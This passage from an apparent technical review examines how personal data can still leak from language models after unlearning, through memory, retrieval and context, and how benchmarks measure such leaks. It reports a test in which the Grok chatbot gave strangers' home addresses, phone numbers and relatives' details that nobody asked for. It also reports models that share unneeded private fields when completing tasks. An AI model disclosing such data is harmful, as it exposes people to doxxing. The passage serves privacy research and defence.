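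This saves computation, but the company still needs a complete list of the data to calculate the average. The ranking also favours typical items. A phone number in an unusual format might have a gradient unlike the others, so it would be left out of the chosen 10%, and the spread would also affect it least. Anyone using this method should check the lowest-ranked items individually.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write synthetic private texts similar to the ones they had found, so that the search for privacy neurons covered more kinds of data. They also used activation patching, which shifts the neurons' activity while the model runs, instead of switching the neurons off. To find the shift, they compared activity on a private text with activity on a copy containing a dummy value such as 000-0000-000. They aimed to move the model towards its behaviour on the dummy text, but the printed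 formula adds the difference in the opposite direction, presumably because of a sign error.

With patching and synthetic data combined, exposure fell for 91 of the 93 memorised numbers and rose for none, and perplexity barely changed (8.83 before, 8.92 after). Exposure still rose for three numbers with patching alone and for four with synthetic data alone. This comparison covers only the memorised numbers, so it doesn't show whether the remedy also helped the much larger group in which exposure had risen for 977 numbers.

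For Marrow, the most direct remedy is to put her whole record in the forget set. Every sensitive field then has its own term in the loss, so its removal doesn't depend on forgetting spreading from another field. If the company adds the record only as one block of text, gradient ascent directly reduces `P(phone | name, employer, email)`, the probability of the phone number after the correct earlier fields. The probability of the number after a plain question with her name changes only through shared weights. The forget set should therefore also include separate questions about each field, in several wordings.

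Some fields may be harder to unlearn than others. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that a step of gradient ascent affected proper nouns more than the common nouns that often describe a person's attributes. In Lin and colleagues' tests of four standard methods, accuracy on the unlearned fields averaged 0.33% for numbers such as birth dates and salaries, but 15% for short text and 20% for longer descriptions. Jeon and colleagues use their risk index to set how strongly each field is unlearned, so a password is unlearned more strongly than a less sensitive detail. But a low-risk field may still be hard to unlearn, in which case the weaker setting could fail to remove it.

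Even when a forget set covers a whole person, indirect questions can still retrieve that person's data. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reports attempts to remove people from image-and-text models. One method reduced accuracy on direct questions about their attributes to 44.76%, but accuracy was still 75.56% when the questions identified the same people through their relations to others. The same could happen on a smaller scale with Marrow's record. A model that no longer gives her phone number when a question names her might still give it for "the colleague who shares an office with Jon Pell", unless the forget set also includes such indirect questions.

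Unlearning the whole record may also remove more than Marrow wants. If she handles deliveries for Corbin Freight, customers may need the model to give out her work phone number. The company would then have to put that number in the retain set and accept that a query for her password might reveal the number. The company should therefore specify which fields to keep, because if the forget set lists only the password, the unlearning method determines what happens to the other fields.

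## Why testing only the requested field overstates protection

Suppose Corbin Freight has tried to make its model unlearn the passwords of Marrow and all her colleagues. The obvious check is to ask the model for each password and count the correct answers. A low count is good evidence that the model no longer gives out passwords on request, but not that it protects the email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses in the same records. The count leaves these out even if some of them appeared in the outputs that the company checked.

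### What a low target rate leaves open

Let `T` be the share of outputs that contain the target attribute. Let `U` be the share that contain some other sensitive attribute of the same person but not the target. The leak rate is then

`L = T + U`, where `U` can be anything from 0 to `1 − T`

`T` therefore sets a lower limit on the leak rate but no upper limit. Running more queries doesn't change this. If none of 3,000 outputs contains the requested password, the company can be about 95% confident that the true value of `T` is below 0.1%, yet all 3,000 outputs might contain a phone number.

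In this invented example, the company asks for 1,000 people's passwords before and after unlearning, and searches the full outputs for every field.

| Output contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The password | 300 | 10 |
| An email address, phone number or street address | 200 | 120 |
| Both the password and another field | 100 | 4 |
| Any of the four fields | 400 | 126 |

If the company scored only the password, it would report a fall from 30% to 1%, a 97% reduction. The leak rate across all fields fell from 40% to 12.6%, a 68.5% reduction. Unlearning also reduced disclosure of the other fields, but 12% of outputs still reveal something from the record other than the password.

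To put an upper limit on the leak rate, the company has to check the same outputs for the other fields. The leak rate cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates, however much the fields overlap. If 7% of outputs contain the email address, 5% the phone number and 3% the street address, the leak rate is at most 1 + 7 + 5 + 3 = 16%. Asking for each field in turn and scoring only that field gives no such limit, because a model might refuse every request for a phone number but still list phone numbers when someone asks for a password.

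In Gu and colleagues' tests of code models, unlearning reduced CodeLlama-34B's direct disclosure by about 90% and its total leak rate by about 85%. For AIXCoder-7B with GA+KL, the reductions were 65% and 55%. Scoring only the requested field would have moderately overstated the improvement, but it would have missed more than 60% of the leaks that remained in each model. Some of those leaks were probably guesses, as the published examples suggest.

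### How benchmarks score an unrequested field

Suppose a query for Marrow's password gets the reply "Her phone number is 555-0142." Several published scoring rules would count this as successful forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the disclosure rate over `N` questions is

`(1/N) × Σ 1[requested item ∈ output]`

The term in the sum is 1 if the output contains the item the question asked for and 0 otherwise, so the phone number adds nothing. Chen and colleagues use the same rule when they test whether someone can recover the data by other means.

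Scoring each item separately can overstate protection because a model can link personal details that have no logical connection. Allen-Zhu and Li's model, for example, linked random birth dates and birth cities. Outside the model, one personal detail seldom implies another. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that nobody can infer a social insurance number from a birthday. Chen and colleagues call such details isolated knowledge because they lack logical connections like the one between France and Paris, but they also ask how a model entangles them.

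Hu and colleagues' scoring can count an answer as forgetting even when it discloses a different private fact. They gave 400 invented people a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. To score a query for the insurance number, they extract the digits from the output, keep at most nine, and compare them with the true number. If the model gave the person's correct birth year instead, this method would score its four digits as a bad guess at the insurance number.

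Maini and colleagues' TOFU has a similar problem because it compares wording. Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025), in *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, list its measures as ROUGE recall and a "truth ratio", which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. ROUGE recall is the share of the reference answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the output. Take the reference answer "Ilse Marrow's password is plum-Kettle-62", which has five words:

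| Output | Matching words | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Ilse Marrow's password is confidential." | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| "Ilse Marrow's password is confidential, but her phone number is 555-0142." | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| "Ilse Marrow's phone number is 555-0142." | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |

A lower score is supposed to mean better forgetting, so the last output ranks best even though only the first discloses nothing. Adding a phone number to the refusal leaves its score unchanged. TOFU does at least put all 20 questions about an author in the forget set, so it tests each fact when a question asks for it.

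Language model judges could avoid these problems, but only if their instructions and reference material cover the whole record. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to judge whether an answer still leaks the fact that the developers wanted to remove. The judge's prompt tells it to consider only the fact that answers the question and to "Ignore writing style and unrelated information." This judge is a secondary check on the paper's main score, and the two agree closely (88% and 89% of facts forgotten). Even without that instruction, the judge would need Marrow's whole record to recognise her phone number, and it receives only the reference answer to the question about her password.

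Cong and colleagues' training method has the same narrow focus. They have a language model split each reference answer into facts and mark which ones answer the question. In the prompt, they write that this category is "not equivalent to privacy", and that a private fact needs unlearning only if it answers the question. They then train the target model to prefer a rewritten answer that leaves out the marked facts and keeps the rest. If the reference answer about Marrow's password also mentioned her email address, the method could train the model to keep disclosing the address.

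Their annotations are broader and cover the sensitive details in each answer that the question had not supplied. Two people marked 1,739 of these details in 400 answers, or more than four per answer. A score based on these annotations would cover some unrequested fields, but only those that appear in the reference answer.

Other benchmarks come closer to covering the whole record. Parii and colleagues created 225 invented profiles with ten questions each and measured the fraction of prompts that elicited "the correct individual's PII". Read literally, this would count a phone number given in reply to a password query, although the definition does not specify whether the item must be the one requested. They also tested links within a record directly, with questions that give one personal detail and ask for another, and questions that reverse the original question. They trained the models to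 recall these links beforehand, so the test may not cover links a model would pick up by itself from an account entry.

Jeon and colleagues check the output for structured fields, such as phone numbers, by looking for the right pattern and the correct value. For names, addresses and hospital records, they ask a language model whether the output contains any personal information, explicit or implied, which could catch a field that nobody requested. Their unlearning method also starts by scanning the model's output for personal data, and its risk index counts all the exposed fields together. Applying that index to the outputs after unlearning would be a simple way to measure what personal data remains exposed.

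Invented records make this kind of scoring practical because the researchers know every value in advance. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues) includes a task on unlearning synthetic biographies that contain sensitive information, which would suit this purpose. For a benchmark based on real web text, someone would first need to assemble each person's record.

### Questions that reach the same person by another route

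Scoring the full output still leaves the choice of questions. A model that no longer answers "What is Ilse Marrow's phone number?" might answer "Whose number is 555-0142?" The benchmark in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* tests such alternatives on six models that process both images and text. The researchers invented 60 people and gave each one 25 attributes and about 24 images, including photographs of faces, fingerprints and documents. They fine-tuned the models on 10,050 direct questions about these people, made them forget one or five of the people, and asked 4,860 questions of four types:

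- attribute access: give an attribute of someone identified by name, face or fingerprint;
- identity access: name the person from an attribute, document or image;
- identity binding: say whether two images or records belong to the same person;
- identity reconstruction: work out a person or relationship from several clues, including links to other people.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model, when the researchers tried to make it forget five people and remember the other 55. It compares ascent and descent with R2MU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the material to be forgotten and was originally developed for text-only reasoning models.

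| Test | Forgotten people: before | Ascent and descent | R2MU | Kept people: before | Ascent and descent | R2MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | 98.6 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 100.0 | 73.3 | 14.1 |
| Identity access | 68.2 | 55.5 | 27.3 | 68.6 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| Identity binding | 42.5 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 59.1 | 1.4 |
| Identity reconstruction | 77.8 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 57.2 |

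With ascent and descent, attribute access fell by more than half while identity binding rose from 42.5% to 77.5%. The researchers conclude that reducing one privacy risk can increase another. The evidence for an increase is weaker than it appears, because every binding question showed two items that belonged to the same person, so "yes" was always correct. The score for the people to be kept also rose, from 34.1% to 59.1%, so unlearning may simply have made the model more inclined to say yes. There were also only 40 binding questions about the people to be forgotten, and the number of correct answers rose from 17 to 31.

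The researchers noticed this kind of bias in another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered yes to all 480 binding questions before learning anything about the people, so they excluded the LLaVA models from their conclusions about binding. Adding pairs of images from different people would show whether the Qwen model had become better at linking records or just more likely to answer yes.

R2MU reduced attribute access the most, but it did so for the people it was meant to keep as well as those it was meant to remove. Access fell to about 16% for the five people to be removed and 14% for the 55 to be kept, roughly where it was before the model learned about any of them. R2MU would rank as the best method in a test that covered only the five.

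This model's reconstruction scores are hard to interpret. Before learning about the invented people, it scored about 27% on the reconstruction questions in one set of results and 57% in another, although nearly all the people were the same, so it is unclear how much of its 73% score after ascent and descent came from memory. The 4-billion-parameter model mentioned in the previous section gives better evidence of memory, because it scored 76% after unlearning but only 24% before learning about the people.

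The researchers also compared questions that ask for a person's attribute (forward) with questions that ask whose attribute it is (reverse), using only pairs that the model had answered correctly in both directions before unlearning. After a method that changes only the language part of the model, the three sizes of Qwen could still answer 17%, 40% and 4% of the forward questions, but 67%, 100% and 60% of the reverse ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, answering 20% of the forward questions and none of the reverse ones. Because the direction that leaks more varies between models, a developer can't tell in advance which one is safe to leave out of the test.

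Testing several routes separately can also understate what an attacker could learn by combining them. After the same method was applied, questions that gave the person's name recovered 25% of the attributes that Qwen3-VL-2B had known, questions with a face recovered 55%, and questions with a fingerprint recovered 41%. Together, the three routes recovered 71%. A low success rate for name-based questions doesn't rule out a high rate for someone who starts with a photograph, just as a low rate for passwords doesn't rule out a high rate for phone numbers.

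Some attributes were easy to guess, however. Across a larger set of tests, at least one route recovered gender every time and medication 99% of the time, but an ID number only 31% of the time. The correct medication entry was "None" for 41 of the 60 people. Unique fields such as ID numbers are therefore much better evidence of what a model remembers about a particular person.

### Facts that stay linked without a name

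Unlearning usually targets questions that name the person. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests whether a model can still link two facts about someone when the question leaves out the name. Each question gives one fact about "the subject" and asks the model to choose another fact about the same subject from several options. The questions cover technology, tennis and acting, and the facts come from Wikipedia.

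Even without unlearning, hiding the name reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy on lesser-known actors by about 21 percentage points. Suppressing answers to questions that include a name can therefore offer some protection, but many links remain available without the name.

Maharjan and Liu trained two 8-billion-parameter models to forget 300 questions and answers about Elon Musk, their main target for unlearning. They tested each model on questions it had originally answered correctly by identifying him. Across three unlearning methods, Qwen3-8B still chose the right fact 58% to 69% of the time. In about nine out of ten cases, it wrote Musk's name in its reasoning before answering. One example linked the Hyperloop transport concept to his company Neuralink.

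They describe this as an "illusion of forgetting", but two of the three methods had barely changed the model's answers to direct questions. Overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.31 to 0.27 with gradient ascent and to 0.28 with ascent and descent. Only NPO, which reduced it to 0.11, clearly shows the contrast they describe. After NPO, the model still answered 65% of the questions without names correctly. The other model, Llama-3-8B, answered only 35% to 40% of these questions correctly, but it also lost much of the information it was supposed to keep about other people.

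The results for less famous subjects are more relevant to someone like Marrow. After NPO, the models never wrote these subjects' names in their reasoning, but they still linked their attributes 60% to 90% of the time. This fits the field-to-field route, in which one detail cues the next. Similarly, someone with Marrow's phone number but not her name might be able to get her street address, and a filter that looks for her name would not catch it.

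A private account entry is harder for a model to recall than a Wikipedia biography, which many other pages repeat. The multiple-choice format also gives the model the correct fact to recognise, whereas a model would have to produce Marrow's street address to disclose it. Maharjan and Liu provide good evidence that links can survive when a name is suppressed, but their percentages therefore do not estimate how often a model would disclose private data.

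Even fully scoring the answers to a wide range of questions shows only what a model outputs in response to those questions. Hu and colleagues found that an auditor with full access to an unlearned model could often still recover private details missing from its direct answers. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) lists earlier studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge. In the paper's own comparison of 12 unlearning methods, some with similar forgetting scores had changed the model's internal workings in very different ways.

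### What an erasure request covers

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, subject to conditions and exceptions. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the right applies regardless of which question reveals the data. If Marrow asks Corbin Freight to erase everything it holds about her, her request covers her phone number as well as her password. A test that requests the password but doesn't check for the phone number covers only part of her request.

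Article 17 does not mention language models or prescribe a test for them. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* combines Articles 4 and 17 with similar provisions in California's privacy law, and infers that a developer should prevent anyone from recovering the person from any linked evidence left in the model. This is a sensible aim for a benchmark, but it is an interpretation. The law's definition of personal data does not by itself settle whether a model that can match two photographs has failed to erase someone.

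Jeon and colleagues describe the GDPR and similar laws as requiring the complete elimination of personal data on request, which leaves out exceptions such as records a company may have to keep to meet a legal obligation. They acknowledge that no legal experts reviewed their work. Parii and colleagues are more cautious, stating that the absence of leaks in their benchmark is one important part of assessing GDPR compliance but does not fully establish it.

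Hu and colleagues argue that auditors have to inspect a model's internals because its answers alone can't show that the data are gone. The argument is strong if "erased" means that nobody could recover the data by any method. It is less clear that the law requires this for data that only an expert with access to the weights could extract. Experiments can show what is recoverable and how much effort it takes, but courts and regulators will have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

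Complete erasure also has a practical problem. Chen and colleagues point out that developers cannot realistically find every piece of private data in the huge collections of web text that models train on. The developers' list of data to remove will therefore be incomplete. If they also use that list to write the test, the test will miss the fields they left in. Marrow could help by supplying her own list of facts and the places where they appear.

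### When only one field was to be removed

Testing only the requested field is appropriate when the person wants only that field removed. If Marrow wants only an old password removed, a model that still reveals her work phone number has not failed, because a model retrained without the password would probably have learned the number too.

Ataee and Triantafillou apply the distinction between untraining and unlearning to benchmarks. They place TOFU's invented authors closer to untraining, which concerns particular data, and hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge closer to unlearning, which concerns a whole concept. A request to remove one password concerns particular data, so it would be unreasonable to require the model to forget that Marrow exists.

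Unlearning can also remove too much. In Cong and colleagues' tests on TOFU, gradient ascent removed all the targeted knowledge but kept only 20% of the knowledge it was supposed to preserve. Their selective method removed 89% and kept 92%. A test that penalised every remaining fact about a person would score gradient ascent higher, even if the developer had promised to keep most of those facts.

The narrow test shows only that the model seldom gives the password in response to the questions tested. Before the company tells Marrow that her personal data are safe, or that the model has forgotten her, it needs to test the other fields and other ways of asking. The difference between these claims matters most when a company publishes a single "forget score" without specifying which fields it covers.

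Even when a company asks for only one field to be unlearned, the rest of the output needs checking, because unlearning could make the model more likely to disclose other fields. Suppose the company asks for passwords to be unlearned, and 12% of password queries then reveal another field. If the rate is also 12% for a model retrained without the passwords, unlearning has done what the company asked. If the retrained model's rate is 4%, password queries are three times as likely to reveal another field as they should be, but a score for the password alone would not show this.

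## When the record is in the model's context or memory

Suppose Corbin Freight has removed every trace of Marrow's record from its model's weights. A stranger might still get her phone number from the company's assistant if the assistant looks employees up in the account system before answering, because the lookup puts the number in the model's context as plain text. Unlearning changes only the weights, so the next request would put the same text in the context again.

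### From a request to an unrequested field

Disclosure by this route usually takes four steps:

1. Someone sends a request, such as "How do I email Ilse Marrow?"
2. The software around the model searches a database, a set of documents or a store of saved notes for related text.
3. The search returns a whole unit of text, such as Marrow's full profile, and the software adds it to the context.
4. The model generates an answer from the request and the added text.

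Suppose a user asks only for a woman's email address, but a search puts every field of her record in the model's context. The answer might add that she is "also on 555-0142, or at 9 Tanner Row". The links between fields that a model learns in training matter much less here, because the model only has to copy. It can copy a random password as easily as an email address, even if it has never processed the record before.

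*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for the memory systems of AI agents, distinguishes two ways of starting the search. The model can request it, or the software can run it automatically before every turn. With automatic search, a profile may enter the context even when the answer doesn't require it.

When a record is held outside the weights, the counterpart of unlearning is to delete it from the store. This is simple for a row in a database but unreliable for an assistant's memory. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues made 100 deletion requests in everyday language and counted a success only if the agent had known the fact before the request and no longer revealed it afterwards. Their own prototype, MilaMem, succeeded 47% of the time and a system called Letta 19%. The other systems never succeeded, partly because the test setup did not give access to every system's deletion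 functions. Even MilaMem only hides a deleted memory from its searches and keeps the original in a log, so if Marrow wants her phone number erased, the company has to check the logs too.

### A deployed chatbot

The best-documented public case involves xAI's chatbot, Grok. In December 2025, Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* described a test in which the technology site Futurism gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Some prompts were just a name and the word "address". Ten answers contained a current home address, seven an old home address and four a work address. Grok flatly refused one request.

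The reporters had asked only for addresses, but Grok frequently added phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives and their addresses. Harrison Dupré doesn't say how many answers included this extra information, and the reporters tested only one version of one product. Their test is good evidence that indirect disclosure happens outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how often.

The details probably came from a web search. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, points out that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data, credited as the source of at least some of the addresses. A broker's page on someone is already a record containing the address and other fields, so a search for the address can easily return the rest. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests from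 the reporters, which suggests that disclosure depends on how a company sets up its chatbot as well as on what is online.

### Contextual integrity

Whether someone requested a field is a poor guide to whether an assistant should disclose it. If Marrow asks her assistant to book a courier to collect a parcel from her home, the message to the courier has to include her address and probably her phone number, though she mentioned neither. A rule against disclosing unrequested fields would prevent the assistant from doing ordinary tasks like this. A stranger who explicitly requests her password, on the other hand, should not get it.

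Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in 2004, offers a better guide. Privacy, in this theory, is a property of flows of information and not of the information itself. A flow is proper if it fits the norms of the setting in which the person originally shared the information. It depends on whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it and for what purpose. The same field can therefore be proper in one message and improper in another:

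| Message the assistant writes for Marrow | Phone | Home address | Password |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a courier collecting a parcel from her home | proper | proper | improper |
| To a customer whose delivery is late | proper, if it is her work number | improper | improper |
| To a conference organiser who wants a short biography | improper | improper | improper |

*It Takes Two* (2026) expresses the ideal as an equation. Let `T` be the task, `A` the information in the context that the task requires, and `D` the rest. If `π` is the model's probability distribution over possible answers, the model should complete the task and satisfy

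`π(· | A, D, T) = π(· | A, T)`

The improper fields should make no difference to the answer. This test resembles the retrained-model standard for unlearning, but checking it takes far less compute because a researcher can delete the improper fields from the context and run the same model again.

The equation is also strict. If the assistant tells the customer, "I can't share Ms Marrow's home address", it withholds the address but reveals that it has it. A model without the address in its context would probably not have mentioned it.

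### How researchers label a field as improper

To measure such disclosure, researchers need a label for each combination of field and task. Three recent benchmarks get their labels in different ways.

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues took their test tasks from a synthetic dataset that Lan and colleagues had made for training models. Each of the 729 tasks asks an agent to write an email or chat message to a particular recipient for a given purpose. The labels mark 1,914 fields as improper to share and 2,110 as permitted. Not every permitted field is necessary, so an agent can leave some out and still write a good message. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues did not independently check the labels' accuracy.

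In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 for the labelling. They invented ten people with an average of 147 attributes each, in areas such as health, money, housing and relationships, and wrote 49 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. One of the people, Douglas Perry, has mild hypertension and earns $72,000 a year. A message to his financial adviser should include his income but not his blood pressure, and a message to his doctor should do the reverse.

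GPT-5 labelled each combination ten times in each of three roles drawn from surveys of privacy attitudes: someone who guards privacy fiercely, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. Mireshghallah and colleagues scored only the cases on which all three roles agreed, so their figures cover only flagrant cases. But because one model played all three roles, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among real people. GPT-5 was also one of the models they tested.

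*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to label facts as proper or improper. Its 265 scenarios concern workplace decisions, and a written policy fixes the correct outcome for each type of decision. Under one policy, a hospital must keep a patient who is not yet stable. If the physician reports that the patient is unstable, that report settles the decision and is the only proper fact. Everything else in the scenario is improper, even if it would be harmless elsewhere. Human experts who labelled a sample agreed with 86.5% of these labels, but the sample covered only the three types of task that concern information technology.

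Gupta and colleagues also divide improper information into three types:

- private details attached to a needed fact, such as the medical appointment that explains why someone is unavailable from 10 to 11;
- distractors, which look relevant to the decision but should not affect it;
- personal facts that have nothing to do with the task.

### How much improper information comes out

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with several memory systems. The software searched the memory automatically before the model wrote each message.

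| Source of the information | Improper fields disclosed | Permitted fields included | Tasks with a helpful message and no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% | 26% | 33% |
| Whole profile in the context | 51% | 97% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 50% | 85% | 23% |
| Letta | 46% | 78% | 23% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 53% | 96% | 27% |
| MilaMem | 35% | 63% | 31% |
| MilaMem with a recall policy | 17% | 57% | 46% |

The first row is a control for guessing. Without a memory, the model disclosed only 1% of the improper fields, through lucky guesses, clues in the task or scoring errors. Nearly all the disclosures in the other rows must therefore have come from the stored information. Researchers who study memorised records need much more elaborate controls to show this.

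With the whole profile in its context, the model repeated almost every permitted field and about half of the fields it should have withheld, so it distinguished between them, but poorly. Splitting records into small pieces did not help much by itself. Mem0, which stores short facts, and HippoRAG 2, which returns whole passages, had leak rates within about three percentage points of each other.

MilaMem had a lower leak rate because it disclosed less of everything. It was not better at selecting fields either, since it disclosed 0.56 percentage points of the improper fields for every percentage point of the permitted ones, against 0.53 with the whole profile. The absolute rates also depend on how an older model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the messages, and nobody had checked its judgements against human ones. Comparisons between the systems are safer because the same model judged them all.

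Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how much leaks over time, counting an attribute as leaked if it appeared in any of five answers to any task for which it was improper. By this measure, GPT-4o leaked 15% of attributes, GPT-5 25% and the open model Qwen-3 32B 69%. GPT-4o also included the smallest share of necessary attributes, 44%, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 58% for Qwen.

These rates can't be compared with those in the table, because they count every attribute that has leaked at least once and so can only rise. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. If an attribute has a 0.1% chance of leaking in each answer, the probability that it leaks at least once in 200 answers is `1 − 0.999²⁰⁰`, or about 18%. A steep rise therefore doesn't mean that the model became more likely to leak data in each answer. The cumulative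 rate is still the relevant one for the person whose data is leaked, because a recipient who has read about a medical condition once will not forget it.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also found that models usually recognised which area of life a task concerned, but not which details within that area the task required. Instructions to protect privacy did not solve this, because the models then tended to share everything or nothing.

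Gupta and colleagues' results for three types of improper information show the same weakness more clearly. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, all the information in each scenario and told it to prioritise privacy. It leaked 0.2% of the unrelated personal facts, 35.7% of the private details attached to needed facts and 42.9% of the distractors. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared in any of three runs. The researchers looked for leaks in the summary of relevant facts that the model wrote before making its decision, so some leaks might never have reached an outside recipient.

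For a record like Marrow's, this is the most useful result in the three studies. Someone who asks how to reach her is unlikely to learn about an old school grade from the same profile. The assistant is much more likely to reveal her phone number and street address, because they look like part of a helpful answer. A test that planted only irrelevant secrets in a profile would make an assistant appear to leak almost nothing.

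Newer models still have this problem. Gupta and colleagues tested them under the same conditions, but counted all three types together, and found leak rates of 19.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 40.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 49.5% for Kimi-K2.5.

### Keeping fields out of the context

The last row of the table above comes from a filter between the memory and the model. A second language model checks each retrieved memory and passes on sensitive information only if the task clearly needs it. When the need is unclear, it withholds the memory. The filter reduced the leak rate from 35% to 17%, while the share of permitted fields in the messages fell from 63% to 57% and the share of helpful messages from 75% to 70%. The messages contained about 357 fewer improper fields and 119 fewer permitted ones. This reflects better selection, unlike the difference between MilaMem and the other systems. With the filter,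 32% of the messages still contained at least one improper field.

This filter can only pass on or withhold a whole entry. If the company stores Marrow's profile as one entry, the filter must either withhold her email address or pass on her street address with it. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues suggest extending the filter so that it can redact one fact and pass on the rest. Storing each field as a separate entry would have a similar effect.

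A language model need not make the decision at all. Ordinary software can apply access rules to each field before anything enters the context:

`context = fields this requester may see ∩ fields this purpose requires`

The symbol ∩ means that a field must be on both lists. Suppose a colleague may see Marrow's email address, work phone number and employer, and the purpose "send an email" requires only the email address. The software then gives the model only the email address. Her password would be on neither list for any request. The model can't copy a field that is not in its context, however the request is worded. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes such a boundary that works with any model.

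The rules depend on accurate information about who is making a request and why. The software should identify the requester from a login, since anyone can type "I'm from personnel". The purpose is harder to establish. A company can offer separate functions for common purposes, such as looking up an email address or arranging a delivery, but somebody has to decide in advance which fields each one returns. The assistant will fail at legitimate tasks if a function omits fields they require, but the model could again disclose any unnecessary field it receives.

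Rules for fields also work poorly on free text. A calendar entry that reads "10–11, medical appointment" has a needed fact and a private detail in one field. Gupta and colleagues found that leaks fell substantially when they supplied a version of the needed fact without the private detail and marked which information was private. They describe this condition as idealised because someone must already have made the judgement that the model was supposed to make.

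Another approach is to divide the data among agents. Gupta and colleagues gave each employee an agent that held only that employee's information and had to ask the other agents for anything else. Averaged over eight models, the leak rate for improper information fell from 36.8% with a single agent to 19.0%. But the agents could also miss information they needed. GPT-5.6-Sol gathered 97.0% of the needed facts as a single agent, but only 53.9% when it had to ask. Adding both private and shared memory helped the agents find more of what they needed, but it also raised the rate at which information was exposed to the wrong colleagues from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the instructions.

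A company can also filter what the model writes. Gupta and colleagues tested two such filters, Privasis and PrivacyChecker, with a single agent. Both reduced the leak rate from 24.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol alone to about 6%. The share of needed facts that remained also fell, from 97.0% to 74.6% with Privasis and 77.9% with PrivacyChecker. For an email address or phone number, a simpler filter can compare the output with the other fields in the record and remove exact matches. It would miss a paraphrase such as "she lives on Tanner Row".

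### Training a model to withhold fields

Training could improve the model's own selection. *It Takes Two* describes a method called SELFCI, which starts from tasks whose fields already have labels. The model first writes an explanation of why each field is proper or improper for the task. The same model then acts as two teachers. One has the explanations for the proper fields in its context and favours complete answers, and the other has those for the improper fields and favours discreet ones. Training adjusts the model, now without any explanations, to minimise

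`λ × KL(π ‖ π_proper) + (1 − λ) × KL(π ‖ π_improper)`

Here `π` is the model's distribution over the next token, `π_proper` and `π_improper` are the teachers' distributions, and KL is the measure of difference introduced earlier. The setting `λ` balances the two aims and is normally 0.5. A token becomes probable only if both teachers give it a reasonable probability, so the trained model should mention the email address the task requires and omit the street address beside it.

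The researchers trained seven models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score for withholding improper fields rose from 35% to 84%, while the score for including the needed ones fell from 68% to 62%. The share of answers that succeeded at both rose from 23% to 53%. All seven models improved on this combined score, but four included fewer needed fields than before. For those four, the researchers overstate the result when they describe it as privacy without loss of usefulness.

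The training also reduced leaks on some other tests. On the profiles from Mireshghallah and colleagues, it cut the share of attributes that Qwen3-4B-Instruct leaked after 48 tasks from about 26% to less than 5%. On PrivacyLens, which tests agents that use tools such as email, the leak rate fell less, from 57% of cases to 47%. For one of the seven models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the rate rose slightly. The researchers scored only final answers, so they did not examine whether the models revealed improper fields in their reasoning or tool calls.

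Gupta and colleagues tested PrivacyAlign, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to respect contextual integrity, and found that it still leaked 76.2% of the information that was improper to share in their scenarios. They suggest that its small size is the cause.

A model can also lose this ability through training that has nothing to do with privacy. For *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful responses. In one, the assistant used any emails and files it could reach, and in the other, it first asked the user for permission. Neither response violated privacy. The researchers fine-tuned copies of several models on one type of response or the other, then tested the models on PrivacyLens, where each had to choose between an action that leaked private information and one that didn't.

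Models trained on the first version lost an average of 70% of their original accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini lost 98%. Models trained to ask permission lost less than 1.5%, so the harm came from the behavior the examples encouraged, not from fine-tuning itself. On the profiles from Mireshghallah and colleagues, the average loss was 15%.

Existing datasets had a similar but weaker effect. GPT-4o-mini lost 24% of its accuracy after training on conversations about emotional experiences, 20% after training on code that printed its internal variables for debugging, and 17% after training on customer-service conversations. It lost less than 2% after training on school mathematics problems. The emotional and customer-service conversations changed the models' scores on a general safety test by at most 2%, so a company that ran only the usual tests would not have noticed the loss of accuracy.

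Goel, Emde and colleagues stress that these failures do not involve recovering training data, and they say it is unclear whether unlearning methods could help. They used the model's internal activity to identify the most harmful tenth of the emotional conversations, and removing those conversations reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24% to 15%. The models they tested are now old, and nobody has shown that current ones are equally fragile.

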